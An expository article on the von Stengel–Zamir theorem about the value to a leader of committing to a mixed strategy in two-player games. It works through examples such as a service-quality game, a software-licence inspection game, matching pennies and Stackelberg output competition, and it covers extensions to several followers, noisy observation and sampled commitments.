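# The von Stengel–Zamir theorem on the value of commitment in leadership games

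## What it means to commit to a mixed strategy

The von Stengel–Zamir theorem concerns the value of moving first in a two-player game. It compares two versions of the game. In the ordinary version, both players choose at the same time. In the other, one player commits to a strategy, and the second player sees it before choosing. This strategy may be random, such as inspecting one shipment in ten at random. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (2004), the game theorists Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir proved that the player who commits does at least as well as he would in simultaneous play. Either version can have several equilibria, so the exact theorem compares the whole set of payoffs he might get in each.

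### The quality game

A game with two actions for each player is enough to show how this works. Turocy and von Stengel (2003), in *Game Theory*, describe it as a game between an internet provider and a possible customer, and the 2004 report has the same payoffs. The provider chooses between good and bad service, and the customer chooses whether to buy. Good service costs the provider more, and he bears some of that cost even if she doesn't buy. She values good service highly, but would rather have no contract than a bad one. The contract cannot guarantee good service because they cannot specify its quality in a verifiable way. The table lists the provider's payoff first.

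| | Customer buys | Customer does not buy |
|---|---|---|
| Good service | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| Bad service | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose first that the game is simultaneous, so neither player sees the other's choice before choosing. Bad service gives the provider 3 instead of 2 if the customer buys, and 1 instead of 0 if she does not. It gives him more whatever she does, so it strictly dominates good service. The customer can work this out and expects bad service. She would then get 0 from buying and 1 from staying away, so she stays away and both players get 1. Both would prefer the top left cell, but they cannot reach it because a provider who expected her to buy would cut the quality.

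A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a given strategy of the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, and a player's payoff in one is a Nash payoff. The quality game has a single Nash equilibrium, bad service and no purchase, so the provider's only Nash payoff is 1.

Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's actions, which are called pure strategies. John Nash showed in 1951 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies. Payoffs are then averages over the possible outcomes. They are constructed to include each player's attitude to risk, so a player who gets 2 or 3 on the toss of a fair coin values this exactly as much as a sure 2.5. In the simultaneous quality game, mixing does not help the provider. Good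 service lowers his payoff by one unit whatever the customer does, so every percentage point of probability he moves onto it lowers his average payoff by a hundredth of a unit.

### Letting the provider go first

In the leadership game, the payoffs are the same, but the provider, as leader, commits to a strategy first. The customer, as follower, sees the commitment and replies. The simplest way to solve this game is to work backwards. We first assume that the provider can commit only to a pure strategy. If he has committed to good service, the customer gets 2 from buying and 1 from not buying, so she buys. If he has committed to bad service, she doesn't buy. The provider therefore gets 2 from committing to good service and 1 from committing to bad service, so he commits to good service. The outcome is (2, 2), which is better for both than anything they could reach by choosing at the same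 time.

Working backwards also rules out another Nash equilibrium, in which the customer plans never to buy, whatever she sees. Against that plan the provider may as well offer bad service, and when he does, she loses nothing by refusing to buy. But if he committed to good service, she would lose a unit by refusing. Subgame perfection excludes equilibria that depend on such plans, because it requires the follower to give a best reply to every commitment the leader could make, including those he does not make. The leader's payoff in a subgame perfect equilibrium of the leadership game is called a leader payoff. Leonardos and Melolidakis (2018), in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games*, formally define the follower's strategy as a function *f* that assigns a reply *f*(*x*) to each mixed strategy *x* of the leader. Both players then receive their ordinary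 payoffs from the pair *x* and *f*(*x*).

If the provider can commit to a mixed strategy, he can get more than 2. Let *p* be the probability of good service. The customer gets 2*p* on average if she buys and 1 if she doesn't, so she buys whenever *p* is above one half. When she buys, the provider gets 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*, so he wants the lowest *p* at which she still buys. At *p* = 0.6 he gets 2.4 and she gets 1.2. At *p* = 0.51 he gets 2.49 and she gets 1.02. At exactly one half she is indifferent, but in equilibrium she buys, because otherwise he could raise *p* slightly and make buying her only best reply. The equilibrium payoffs are therefore 5/2 for the provider and 1 for the customer.

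The customer is now back at the payoff she had with no contract, so the provider, as leader, gets all the gains from trade, which the two shared under the pure commitment. The half-half mixture reduces their total payoff from 4 units under guaranteed good service to 3.5, but gives the provider a larger payoff.

If the customer commits first instead, bad service is still the provider's best reply to anything she does, so the most she can secure is a payoff of 1, by refusing to buy. Turocy and von Stengel use this reversed order as a warning about first-mover advantage. Leading neither helps nor hurts the customer, and she would be better off letting the provider lead with a pure commitment to good service.

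### Why the commitment must bind, and why the follower must see it

In both versions the provider commits to something he would not choose if he were free. Good service is a strictly dominated action, and so is the half-half mixture, because certain bad service gives him half a unit more in each column. Once the customer has bought, switching to bad service would raise his payoff from 2 to 3 if he had committed to good service, and from 2.5 to 3 if he had committed to the mixture. The customer knows this, so an announcement that he remains free to break has no effect on her. Conitzer (2016) makes this point in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* with a game of almost the same structure, in which a player who merely says that she will play the dominated action has an incentive to back out, and her opponent replies as though she had said nothing.

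A binding commitment does not help if the customer cannot see it. Her decision cannot then depend on what the provider has committed to, so he would commit to bad service, and the two would again end up at (1, 1). Turocy and von Stengel therefore define commitment as both choosing a strategy irrevocably and informing the other player of it.

A mixed commitment is harder to keep than a pure one. Suppose the provider tosses his coin and it comes up "good service". He would then rather pretend that it had come up "bad service", so something must force him to abide by the result as well as to toss the coin. The customer cannot detect cheating from a single delivery, because an honest half-half provider also delivers bad service half the time.

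### Seeing the odds without seeing the outcome

When the provider in the quality game commits to a half-half mixture, the customer sees the probabilities and must reply before she learns the result. The mixture gives him 5/2 only because she has to make one decision to cover both outcomes. Tossing a coin to decide what to commit to is different, because the customer sees how the coin lands before she replies. On heads he is bound to good service, she buys, and he gets 2. On tails he is bound to bad service, she stays away, and he gets 1. His average is 1.5, which is less than the 2 he would get by simply committing to good service. As Conitzer observes, randomising over pure commitments can never beat the best of them, because the follower replies to each one separately and an average cannot exceed its largest term.

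Whether a real leader can commit to a mixed strategy in this sense depends on what the follower observes. If she sees his action before she chooses hers, he gains nothing by randomising. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2024), in *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers*, contrast this with cases where followers know how often the leader takes each action over the long run, but not which one he will take on the day they decide.

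In an example from Turocy and von Stengel, a software vendor can check whether a customer is complying with her licence. If she complies and he does not inspect, both get 0. If she cheats and he does not inspect, she gains 10 and he loses 10. If he inspects and catches her cheating, she loses 90 and he loses 6. If he inspects and she is complying, he loses 1 and she gets 0. In the only equilibrium of the simultaneous game, he inspects with probability 1/10 and she cheats with probability 1/5, which gives him −2 on average. If he commits to inspecting every time, she complies and he gets −1. He does better by committing to inspect just over one time in ten, so that she knows the rate but not whether he will inspect in a given month. She still complies, because she would lose on average by cheating, and his average loss falls to about 0.1.

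### A game in which a pure commitment hurts

Committing to a pure strategy gives the leader more than simultaneous play does in the quality game and the inspection game, but less in matching pennies. In matching pennies, each player lays down a coin, and the leader wins 1 from the follower if the coins show the same face and loses 1 to her if they differ. In the only equilibrium of simultaneous play, both players choose heads and tails with equal probability, and each gets 0 on average. A leader who commits to heads and lets the follower see it loses 1 for certain, because the follower answers with tails.

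If he commits instead to heads with probability *p*, his average payoff is 2*p* − 1 when she plays heads and 1 − 2*p* when she plays tails. She picks whichever is worse for him, so he does best with *p* = 1/2, where both payoffs are 0. Committing to these odds neither helps nor hurts him, even though she knows them exactly, whereas he would lose every time if she could see the coin itself.

In *Randomization of threats and promises*, Schelling (1959) explains that players in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, randomise to stop the adversary from anticipating their play. The provider in the quality game mixes only because half is the smallest share of good service for which the customer will buy. He does not need to be unpredictable, and would happily make exactly half the service good without randomising if he could.

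### Where the idea came from

The German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg introduced the leader and the follower in 1934, in a study of markets with few sellers. He started from Antoine Cournot's 1838 model, in which two firms choose at the same time how much to produce and a larger total output lowers the price. In Turocy and von Stengel's version, the firms make memory chips, and the profit per chip is 12 dollars minus the total number of chips in millions. If they choose simultaneously, each firm makes 4 million chips and earns 16 million dollars. If one firm can commit first, it makes 6 million chips, its rival cuts back to 3 million, and their profits are 18 million and 9 million dollars. Here too the leader is tempted to renege, because with the rival at 3 million chips it could earn 20 million dollars by dropping back to 4 million chips. If the rival expected that, it would not have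 cut its output. The leader in this model commits to a definite quantity and doesn't need to randomize.

Mixed commitments entered the theory separately, through John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's attempt in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) to define good play in a zero-sum game. Each player's result depends on the other's choice, so neither faces a simple maximisation problem. According to Leonardos and Melolidakis, von Neumann and Morgenstern got round this with two auxiliary games. In the first, one player chooses a mixed strategy and the other replies, knowing the probabilities but not the action drawn. In the second, the players swap roles. Each auxiliary game has a clear best way to play, and by the minimax theorem, which von Neumann had proved in 1928, both give the same payoffs. This common result is the value of the original game, which is 0 for matching pennies.

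Outside zero-sum games, the two orders of play generally give different results. In the quality game, the provider gets 5/2 when he leads and 1 when he follows, so the game has no single value, and the players might disagree about who should move first.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about bargaining and nuclear deterrence, made that fight his subject in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). His central idea was that a bargainer's power to constrain an adversary can depend on his power to bind himself. For example, the provider gives up the option of bad service and so gets a customer he could not otherwise have had. In a short retrospective, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school, while he was reading reviews of von Neumann and Morgenstern's book rather than the book itself.

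In their 2004 report, von Stengel and Zamir took Stackelberg's order of play, allowed the leader to commit to a mixed strategy as von Neumann and Morgenstern had, and compared the result with the equilibria of the simultaneous game for finite two-player games in general. A revised version appeared as a discussion paper in 2009, and the journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published the final article, *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, in 2010. A set of strategies is convex if it contains every blend of any two of its members, as the set of mixed strategies does. The 2010 article starts from the wider class of games with convex strategy sets, then applies the results to finite games. It also fully covers finite games in which payoffs tie. Earlier writers had usually assumed that the follower would break ties either in the leader's favour or to his harm.

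## What the theorem says and why it is true

Let *L* be the lowest leader payoff in a game and *H* the highest. For every finite two-player game, von Stengel and Zamir proved four things:

- The leader payoffs are all the numbers from *L* to *H*, with no gaps.
- *H* is at least as high as every Nash payoff.
- *L* is at least as high as the lowest Nash payoff.
- In a generic game *L* and *H* are equal, so the leader has a single payoff, at least as high as every Nash payoff.

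A generic game has no coincidental ties among its payoffs. Drawing all the payoffs at random from a continuous range produces a generic game with probability one.

### Why "commitment never hurts" is too short

"Commitment never hurts", a common shorthand for the theorem, is true only if the leader chooses his commitment well. A player who commits to heads in matching pennies loses every time. The shorthand can also fail when there are ties, because the theorem compares only the lowest leader payoff with the lowest Nash payoff, and the highest with the highest. It does not rule out a leader payoff that is lower than some Nash payoff of the same game.

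This can happen in the small game below, where the leader chooses the row and his payoff comes first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5, 1 | 9, 1 |
| Bottom | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Top gives the leader more than Bottom in either column, so he plays Top in every Nash equilibrium. The follower then gets 1 whatever she does. She may play Right with any probability *q*, which gives him 5 + 4*q*, so his Nash payoffs run from 5 to 9. If he leads, he commits to Top, she is again indifferent, and his payoff can again be anything from 5 to 9. He could therefore get 9 in simultaneous play, when she chooses Right, but 5 as leader, only because she breaks the tie by choosing Left instead.

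Such ties are unlikely when the payoffs are arbitrary numbers but common when each strategy is a plan for a longer game, because two plans that differ only in a situation that never comes up give both players the same payoffs.

### Committing to an equilibrium strategy

*H* is at least as large as the leader's payoff in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. If the leader commits to his strategy from such an equilibrium, the follower's equilibrium strategy is by definition a best reply. If she mixes several actions, each must be a best reply on its own, because otherwise she would do better to drop the worse ones. The leader's Nash payoff is an average of his payoffs against these actions, so he gets at least that much by committing if she chooses the one that is best for him.

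In the inspection game, he gains a lot. These are the payoffs, with the software vendor's first:

| | Customer complies | Customer cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor inspects | −1, 0 | −6, −90 |
| Vendor does not inspect | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the vendor inspects with probability 1/10. Cheating then gives the customer 9/10 × 10 − 1/10 × 90 = 0 on average, the same as complying. The vendor, however, gets −0.1 on average if she complies and −9.6 if she cheats. In equilibrium she cheats with probability 1/5, so his expected payoff is 4/5 × (−0.1) + 1/5 × (−9.6) = −2.

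If he commits to the same inspection probability of 1/10 and she replies by complying, his payoff rises from −2 to −1/10, and hers stays at 0. In the simultaneous game she could not comply with certainty, because a vendor who expected that would stop inspecting, and then she would want to cheat. A vendor who has committed can't lower the inspection probability, so she has no reason to cheat.

### Making the follower choose the favourable reply

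So far the argument depends on an indifferent customer doing what the vendor wants. He can remove her indifference by inspecting slightly more often, which barely lowers his payoff. At a rate of 0.11 he gets −0.11, and at 0.101 he gets −0.101. He can therefore get as close to −0.1 as he likes, however she breaks ties.

In every subgame perfect equilibrium she complies when the rate is exactly 1/10, just as the customer in the quality game buys at exactly one half, and the vendor gets −1/10. We don't have to assume that she wants to help him. If she cheated at 1/10 with positive probability, he would prefer a slightly higher rate, but he could always do better by moving that rate closer to 1/10. He would have no best commitment, so the two strategies could not be an equilibrium.

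The general argument uses the best-reply region of each follower action, which is the set of commitments against which that action is a best reply. In the inspection game, a commitment is a number between 0 and 1. Cheating is a best reply from 0 to 1/10 and complying from 1/10 to 1, so the two regions share only the point 1/10. If the leader has three actions, the commitments form a triangle. The best-reply regions divide it into pieces with straight sides, because the follower's average payoff is linear in the leader's probabilities.

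An action of the follower is inducible if it is her only best reply to at least one commitment. Suppose *j* is inducible and *z* is a commitment to which it is her only best reply. Suppose also that *j* ties with other actions as a best reply to *x*, the commitment the leader would like to make. He can commit instead to the mixture (1 − ε)*x* + ε*z*, where ε is a small positive number. No other action does better than *j* against *x*, and every other action does worse against *z*, so every other action does worse against the mixture and she must play *j*. The leader's payoff differs from what *x* and *j* would have given him by at most a fixed multiple of ε, and he can make ε as small as he likes.

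In a generic game, every action that is a best reply to some strategy is inducible. The leader can therefore force the favourable reply to his equilibrium strategy, and *L* and *H* coincide. A follower can still be indifferent in a generic game, as the customer is. The usual formal condition, which Leonardos and Melolidakis call non-degeneracy, is that no mixed strategy has more pure best replies than actions it mixes. The vendor's one-in-ten mixture satisfies this condition because it uses two actions and has two best replies. In the game with Top and Bottom, the pure strategy Top violates it because it uses only one action but has two best replies.

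Leonardos and Melolidakis use similar small shifts to determine when the leader strictly gains. They consider generic games with an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions. The leader can improve on his equilibrium payoff by committing, unless his equilibrium strategy already maximises his worst-case payoff. In matching pennies it does, and he gains nothing. In the inspection game, the vendor would maximise his worst-case payoff by inspecting every time, which guarantees him only −6. His equilibrium strategy is different, so he can improve on his equilibrium payoff of −2 by committing.

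They also show that in a generic game, an optimal commitment to a pure strategy is always part of a Nash equilibrium. The follower has only one best reply to such a commitment, so she would not change it if the leader mixed in a little of another action. If another action gave the leader a higher payoff against that reply, he could gain by mixing some of it in, and the pure commitment would not be optimal. So if an optimal commitment in a generic game gives the leader a higher payoff than every Nash equilibrium, it must be a mixed strategy.

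### Replies the leader cannot induce

When the follower's payoffs tie, a small shift in the leader's commitment doesn't always break the tie in his favor. In the game with Top and Bottom, the leader wants the follower to play Right, but Right is a best reply only if he plays Top with certainty, and even then it ties with Left. If he puts any probability on Bottom, Left becomes strictly better for her. More generally, the leader cannot make an action the follower's only best reply exactly when some other strategy of hers, possibly a mixed one, gives her at least as much against every commitment.

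To obtain the bound on *L*, we assume for now that no two of the follower's actions give her the same payoff against every commitment. We then delete every action that the leader cannot induce. The follower still has a best reply to every commitment among the remaining actions, because the region of a deleted action is too thin to cover any area (it may be a line or a point in the triangle, for instance). The regions of the remaining actions include their own edges, so together they cover the whole space.

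The smaller game has a Nash equilibrium, as every finite game does. This equilibrium is also an equilibrium of the original game, because no deleted action would give the follower more than her best remaining one. She uses only inducible actions in it, so the leader can commit to a slightly altered version of his equilibrium strategy that makes her choose whichever of those actions suits him best. However she breaks ties, he gets at least his equilibrium payoff, less an amount as small as he likes. So *L* is at least as high as one of his Nash payoffs, and hence at least as high as the lowest.

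The argument cannot give a stronger bound, because deleting actions may remove the equilibria the leader likes best. In the game with Top and Bottom, deleting Right removes the equilibrium that gives him 9 and leaves the equilibrium of Top and Left, which gives him 5.

Two of the follower's actions are duplicates if they always give her the same payoff, even if they give the leader different ones. Neither can be her only best reply, so the leader may be able to get her to choose from the pair but not to choose a particular member of it. To find what he can guarantee, he has to assume that she will choose the action in each set of duplicates that is worst for him. The bound on *L* still holds, which we can prove by adding a third player who chooses within each set of duplicates and wants the leader to do badly. This three-player game has a Nash equilibrium. The third player's choices don't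 affect the follower's payoff, so the same play is an equilibrium of the original game, and the leader gets no more than *L* in it.

Leonardos and Melolidakis give formulas for both ends of the interval. Write *a*(*x*, *j*) for the leader's payoff when he commits to *x* and she replies with *j*, and *X*(*j*) for the best-reply region of *j*. Then

*H* = max over all *j*, and over all *x* in *X*(*j*), of *a*(*x*, *j*)

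*L* = max over *j* in *D*, and over all *x* in *X*(*j*), of the lowest *a*(*x*, *k*) among *j* and its duplicates *k*

where *D* contains the actions whose regions are not thin. Every payoff between *L* and *H* is possible because the follower may randomise when she is indifferent. At the commitment that gives the leader *H*, she also has a best reply that gives him *L* or less, and by mixing the two she can give him anything in between.

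Leonardos and Melolidakis object to the earlier assumptions about ties because an indifferent follower has no reason to help or harm the leader, so he should not plan on either. They therefore treat *L* as the value of being the leader, since he can secure it against any follower who maximises her own payoff.

Giving the leader an extra action never lowers *L* or *H*, because he can leave it out of his commitment, but it can lower his Nash payoff. In the quality game, a provider who could not offer bad service would get 2 in simultaneous play. Adding the option of bad service reduces this to 1 but raises his payoff as leader to 5/2.

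### Finding the best commitment

The formula for *H* leads directly to a way of computing it. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published this method in 2006, in *Computing the optimal strategy to commit to*. For each action *j* of the follower, one looks for the commitment that is best for the leader among those to which *j* is a best reply. This is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear expression subject to linear constraints. If *x*ᵢ is the probability of the leader's action *i*, and *a*ᵢⱼ and *b*ᵢⱼ are the leader's and the follower's payoffs, the program for *j* is:

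maximise Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*a*ᵢⱼ

subject to Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*b*ᵢⱼ ≥ Σᵢ *x*ᵢ*b*ᵢₖ for every other action *k* of the follower,

where the *x*ᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. If *j* is never a best reply, the program has no solution. The largest of the maxima is *H*.

The inspection game has two programs, one for each response. Let *p* be the probability of inspection. For compliance, the vendor maximises −*p* subject to 0 ≥ 10 − 100*p*, which gives *p* = 1/10 and a payoff of −0.1. For cheating, he maximises −10 + 4*p* subject to 10 − 100*p* ≥ 0, which also gives *p* = 1/10 but a payoff of −9.6. The first program has the higher maximum, so he commits to 1/10 and she complies.

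Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Checking the leader's possible commitments one by one would be impossible, because there are infinitely many. Even if he has only ten actions and rounds every probability to a whole percentage point, he has more than four trillion commitments to check. Nash equilibria are harder to find than optimal commitments. As Conitzer notes, computing even one equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete, a kind of result that usually leads computer scientists to stop looking for a fast general method.

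The optimal commitment need not be unique, even in a generic game. In an example from Leonardos and Melolidakis, the leader gets 3.5 either by mixing two actions equally or by playing a third action with certainty, but the follower gets 2.5 in the first case and only 1 in the second.

### Comparison with correlated equilibrium

The theorem also covers correlated equilibria, a wider class of outcomes than Nash equilibria. In this kind of equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random from a distribution that both players know. The mediator tells each player only his or her own action, and each does best to follow the recommendation if the other does. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the two actions are drawn independently, so a player learns nothing from the recommendation about what the other will do.

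Suppose two drivers reach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends.

| | Yield | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Go | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

A mediator picks one of the three cells other than the crash, each with probability 1/3. A driver who hears "go" knows that the other will yield, and so goes. A driver who hears "yield" thinks the other is equally likely to yield or to go. Yielding then gives 4 on average and going gives 3.5, so this driver obeys too. Each driver gets 5 on average, more than the 14/3 they would get in the equilibrium where both randomise independently.

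The mediator tells the column driver to yield two-thirds of the time, and in those cases the row driver averages 6.5. In the remaining third, he yields while she goes, and he gets 2. If the row driver leads instead, he can avoid that outcome by committing to yield or go with equal probability. These are the same odds she assigned to his actions when the mediator told her to yield, so she yields, and he averages 6.5. He can do better still by committing to go, which gives him 7.

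The same reasoning works for any correlated equilibrium. After each recommendation, the follower has some belief about the leader's action, and the recommended action is a best reply to that belief. The leader can commit to the mixed strategy that matches any one of these beliefs. His correlated equilibrium payoff is an average over the recommendations, so the best of them gives him at least that much. *H* is therefore at least his highest correlated equilibrium payoff. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so his lowest correlated equilibrium payoff is at most his lowest Nash payoff, which is at most *L*.

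Conitzer and Korzhyk (2011), in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, found a shorter proof by merging the linear programs for the follower's actions into one. The merged program chooses a probability for every pair of actions, and its constraints make the follower willing to obey each recommendation. A correlated equilibrium must also make the leader willing to obey, but the merged program omits those constraints because he is committed. Adding them back cannot raise the maximum, so no correlated equilibrium gives him more than the merged program does.

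This maximum is again *H*. A leader who sends several different recommendations does at least as well by always sending the one that gives him the highest average payoff, and the follower learns nothing from a constant recommendation. So with two players, a leader who can commit to a mixed strategy gains nothing from also being able to send private recommendations. In Conitzer and Korzhyk's tests on games with 50 actions for each player, the merged program was usually much faster than the separate ones, and was slower only for random zero-sum games.

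### Strategies that are not mixtures

Von Stengel and Zamir's 2010 theorem starts from convex strategy sets, so it also covers games in which the players don't randomise, such as Stackelberg's two chip makers. Each firm chooses its output from a continuous range, which is a convex set. If the leader makes *q* million chips, the rival has exactly one most profitable reply, (12 − *q*)/2 million. Because there are no ties, *L* and *H* both equal 18 million dollars, compared with a Nash payoff of 16 million.

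The argument that leader payoffs have no gaps also applies beyond mixed strategies, provided that the follower's best replies to each commitment form a convex set and the leader's payoff varies continuously over that set. Mixed strategies in a finite game meet both conditions, because any mixture of two best replies is itself a best reply and the leader's payoff is linear in the follower's probabilities.

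## Where the leader's advantage shrinks or disappears

The theorem covers a leader who faces one follower, can commit to any strategy, and knows that she will observe it exactly. If any of these conditions fails, he may gain much less by committing, and may even do worse than in simultaneous play.

### More than one follower

Von Stengel and Zamir showed in 2004 that the lower bound fails when one player faces a team of two. In a story with the same payoffs as their example, a guard protects one of two warehouses, north or south. Two thieves each choose a warehouse without consulting each other, and can steal only if they meet. The guard loses 4 if they meet at the unguarded warehouse, 1 if they meet at the guarded one, and nothing if they miss each other. Both thieves want to maximize his loss.

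In simultaneous play the guard has three Nash payoffs. In one equilibrium, both thieves go north, he guards north, and he gets −1. Neither thief would switch, because a thief who went south alone would steal nothing. In another, all three players toss a coin to choose. The thieves meet half the time and he loses 5/2 on average when they do, so he gets −5/4. In a third, he always guards north, each thief independently goes north with probability 4/5, and he gets −4/5.

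If the guard leads, the thieves learn his probabilities before they choose. Suppose they always meet at the warehouse he guards less. His best choice is then to guard each warehouse half the time, which gives him −5/2. This is a subgame perfect equilibrium, again because neither thief gains by going elsewhere alone. His lowest payoff as leader is therefore −5/2, twice as bad as his worst Nash payoff.

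In simultaneous play, if the thieves settled on the north warehouse, the guard would respond by guarding it, but he cannot do so once he has committed to even odds. Nor can he steer the thieves by adjusting his odds slightly, as he could with a single indifferent follower, because a thief who expects the other to go north strictly prefers to go north too. If a single thief controlled both choices, the guard would get −5/2 in simultaneous play as well, so by committing he loses the benefit of facing opponents who cannot coordinate.

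The upper bound still holds, for the same reason as with one follower, so −4/5 remains possible, but the guard cannot count on it. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, object to the usual assumption that several followers will play the leader's favourite equilibrium. They show that relying on it can be disastrous for the leader, and instead study one who plans for the worst equilibrium.

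### Partial commitment

Some leaders can rule out actions but cannot commit to a particular one. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2024), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, model a leader who first picks a set of actions from a fixed list. The follower sees the set, and then both players choose their actions at the same time, with the leader restricted to that set.

In one of their examples, two firms choose how much to produce. A firm that makes *x* while its rival makes *y* earns *x* − *xy* − 0.6*x*². In simultaneous play, each firm makes 5/11 and earns about 0.124. Now suppose one firm must first choose between two sets of outputs. The middle set contains outputs above 1/8 and up to 1/3, and the outer set contains the rest.

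If the leading firm chooses the outer set, its rival may expect it to make 1/8 and therefore produce about 0.73 itself. The leader would then prefer to make about 0.23, but the outer set excludes that output. Its best remaining choice is 1/8, as the rival expected, and it earns only 0.024. To avoid this, the leader chooses the middle set, makes 1/3 and earns about 0.081, a third less than in simultaneous play.

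The leader would instead get its simultaneous payoff if the rival expected an output of 5/11, which is in the outer set. Bizzotto and colleagues prove that a leader always gets at least its lowest simultaneous payoff if the sets are intervals that cover all its actions without overlapping. The outer set has a gap in the middle, so it is not an interval. The leader has the same guarantee if it may decline to commit and keep every action open, which it cannot do in this example.

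### A commitment seen through noise

Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, argued that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates the first-mover advantage. In the quality game, suppose the provider irrevocably chooses good or bad service, and the customer gets a report of his choice that is right 99 times in 100. If she is certain that he chooses good service, she will treat any report of bad service as an error and buy anyway. But then he would do better to choose bad service. The only equilibrium in which neither player randomises is bad service and no purchase, as in simultaneous play.

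Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed equilibria. When the noise is small, the game always has a mixed equilibrium with an outcome close to the one under perfect observation. In the quality game, the provider chooses good service 99% of the time. The customer always buys after a good report, and buys about 49% of the time after a bad one. A bad report is equally likely to come from bad service or from an error, so she is indifferent between buying and not buying. The provider is indifferent between good and bad service, because bad service earns him more if she buys but makes her less likely to buy. He gets about 1.99, almost the 2 he would get if she saw his choice perfectly.

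Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) found in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that in generic games with any number of players, at least one subgame perfect outcome survives small noise in this approximate sense. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* tested Bagwell's prediction in an experiment on four versions of a game like his, with signals of different quality. The behaviour of experienced players did not support the prediction.

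A small cost of observing the leader's action can reduce the leader's advantage more than noise does. Morgan and Vardy (2013) show in *The Fragility of Commitment* that if the follower must pay to observe the action, many standard games have the same equilibrium payoffs as if she could not observe it. In Stackelberg's output competition, for example, the leading firm has a single most profitable output for any given probability that its rival looks, so it does not randomise. The rival can predict that output and has no reason to pay to observe it.

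The quality game is different, because the provider is willing to randomise. If looking lowers the customer's payoff by 0.01, there is an equilibrium in which he chooses good service 99% of the time, and she looks half the time and otherwise buys without looking. His payoff is then 2. Morgan and Vardy also find that commitment regains its value if players sometimes make mistakes.

### Learning a mixture from past actions

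Mixed commitments are harder to observe, because followers usually see past actions rather than probabilities. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) models a follower who sees independent draws from the leader's mixture. She treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities and plays a best reply to them.

Suppose the customer in the quality game looks at an odd number of past deliveries and buys if most were good. If the provider has committed to good service exactly half the time, she buys with probability 1/2. He gets 5/2 when she buys and 1/2 when she does not, so he averages 3/2. He would get 2 by committing to good service every time.

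Showing her more deliveries does not help, because her estimate comes closer to one half but still falls on the wrong side half the time. Muthukumar and Sahai prove that this kind of loss persists however many draws the follower sees, in games where the leader has two actions, his optimal commitment is mixed, and his payoff drops suddenly at that commitment. In one of their examples, the leader's ideal payoff is 1/2, but he gets 0 after any finite number of draws.

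The provider can recover most of the loss by committing to good service slightly more often. If he chooses 60% and she has seen 101 deliveries, she wrongly stays away only about 2% of the time, and he gets about 2.36. With a longer record he could safely move closer to one half. For games in general, Muthukumar and Sahai construct adjusted commitments whose shortfall from the ideal payoff shrinks almost as fast as one over the square root of the number of draws. In their tests on random games where a defender protects one of five targets and an attacker chooses one to attack, these commitments did much better on average than the standard optimal ones, even after very many draws.

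Seeing only draws from the leader's commitment, rather than the commitment itself, gives the follower no advantage over him if the optimal commitment is pure, because every draw is the same. Sampling doesn't hurt the leader in zero-sum games either, because the follower's best reply is already the worst one for him, so her mistakes can only help him. In one zero-sum example, his payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4 if she sees only one draw.

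### Why the best mixed commitment is fragile

The provider is vulnerable to sampling because his best commitment leaves the customer exactly indifferent. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, proved that almost every optimal mixed commitment has this weakness. They call an optimal commitment unstable if the follower has another best reply to it that gives the leader less. If both players' payoffs are random draws from a continuous range, then with probability one the leader has a single optimal commitment, which is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. (Leonardos and Melolidakis's example with two optimal commitments depends on an exact coincidence in the leader's payoffs.)

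The leader's payoff is linear within the best-reply region of each follower action, so it is highest at a corner of that region. Every corner is either a pure strategy or a point on the border with another region, where the follower is indifferent between two actions. The leader would be indifferent between them too only by coincidence. This happens in matching pennies because the game is zero-sum, so the leader is indifferent whenever the follower is.

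The leader can still get as close to *H* as he likes by committing to something just beside the tie, but he has to decide how close to go. In the quality game, his options look like this:

| Share of good service | Provider's payoff if she buys | Provider's payoff if she refuses | Customer's loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 2.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
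| 0.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

A refusal always lowers the provider's payoff by 2, while raising the probability of good service from 0.50 to 0.51 lowers it by only 0.01. The increase is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a refusal by more than half a percentage point. At 0.51, however, the customer loses so little by refusing that a small misjudgement could still lead her to refuse. If the provider thinks she might choose any reply that gives her a payoff within 0.2 of her best, he should offer good service slightly more than 60% of the time and accept a payoff slightly below 2.4. Bulinski and colleagues also warn against staying too close to the tie.

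They also show that the leader's possible loss at the tie is seldom tiny. They fix the follower's payoffs and draw the leader's at random between −*W* and *W*. The probability that the leader's optimal commitment is mixed and that the wrong reply would lower his payoff by at most Δ is then at most a constant times Δ/*W*.

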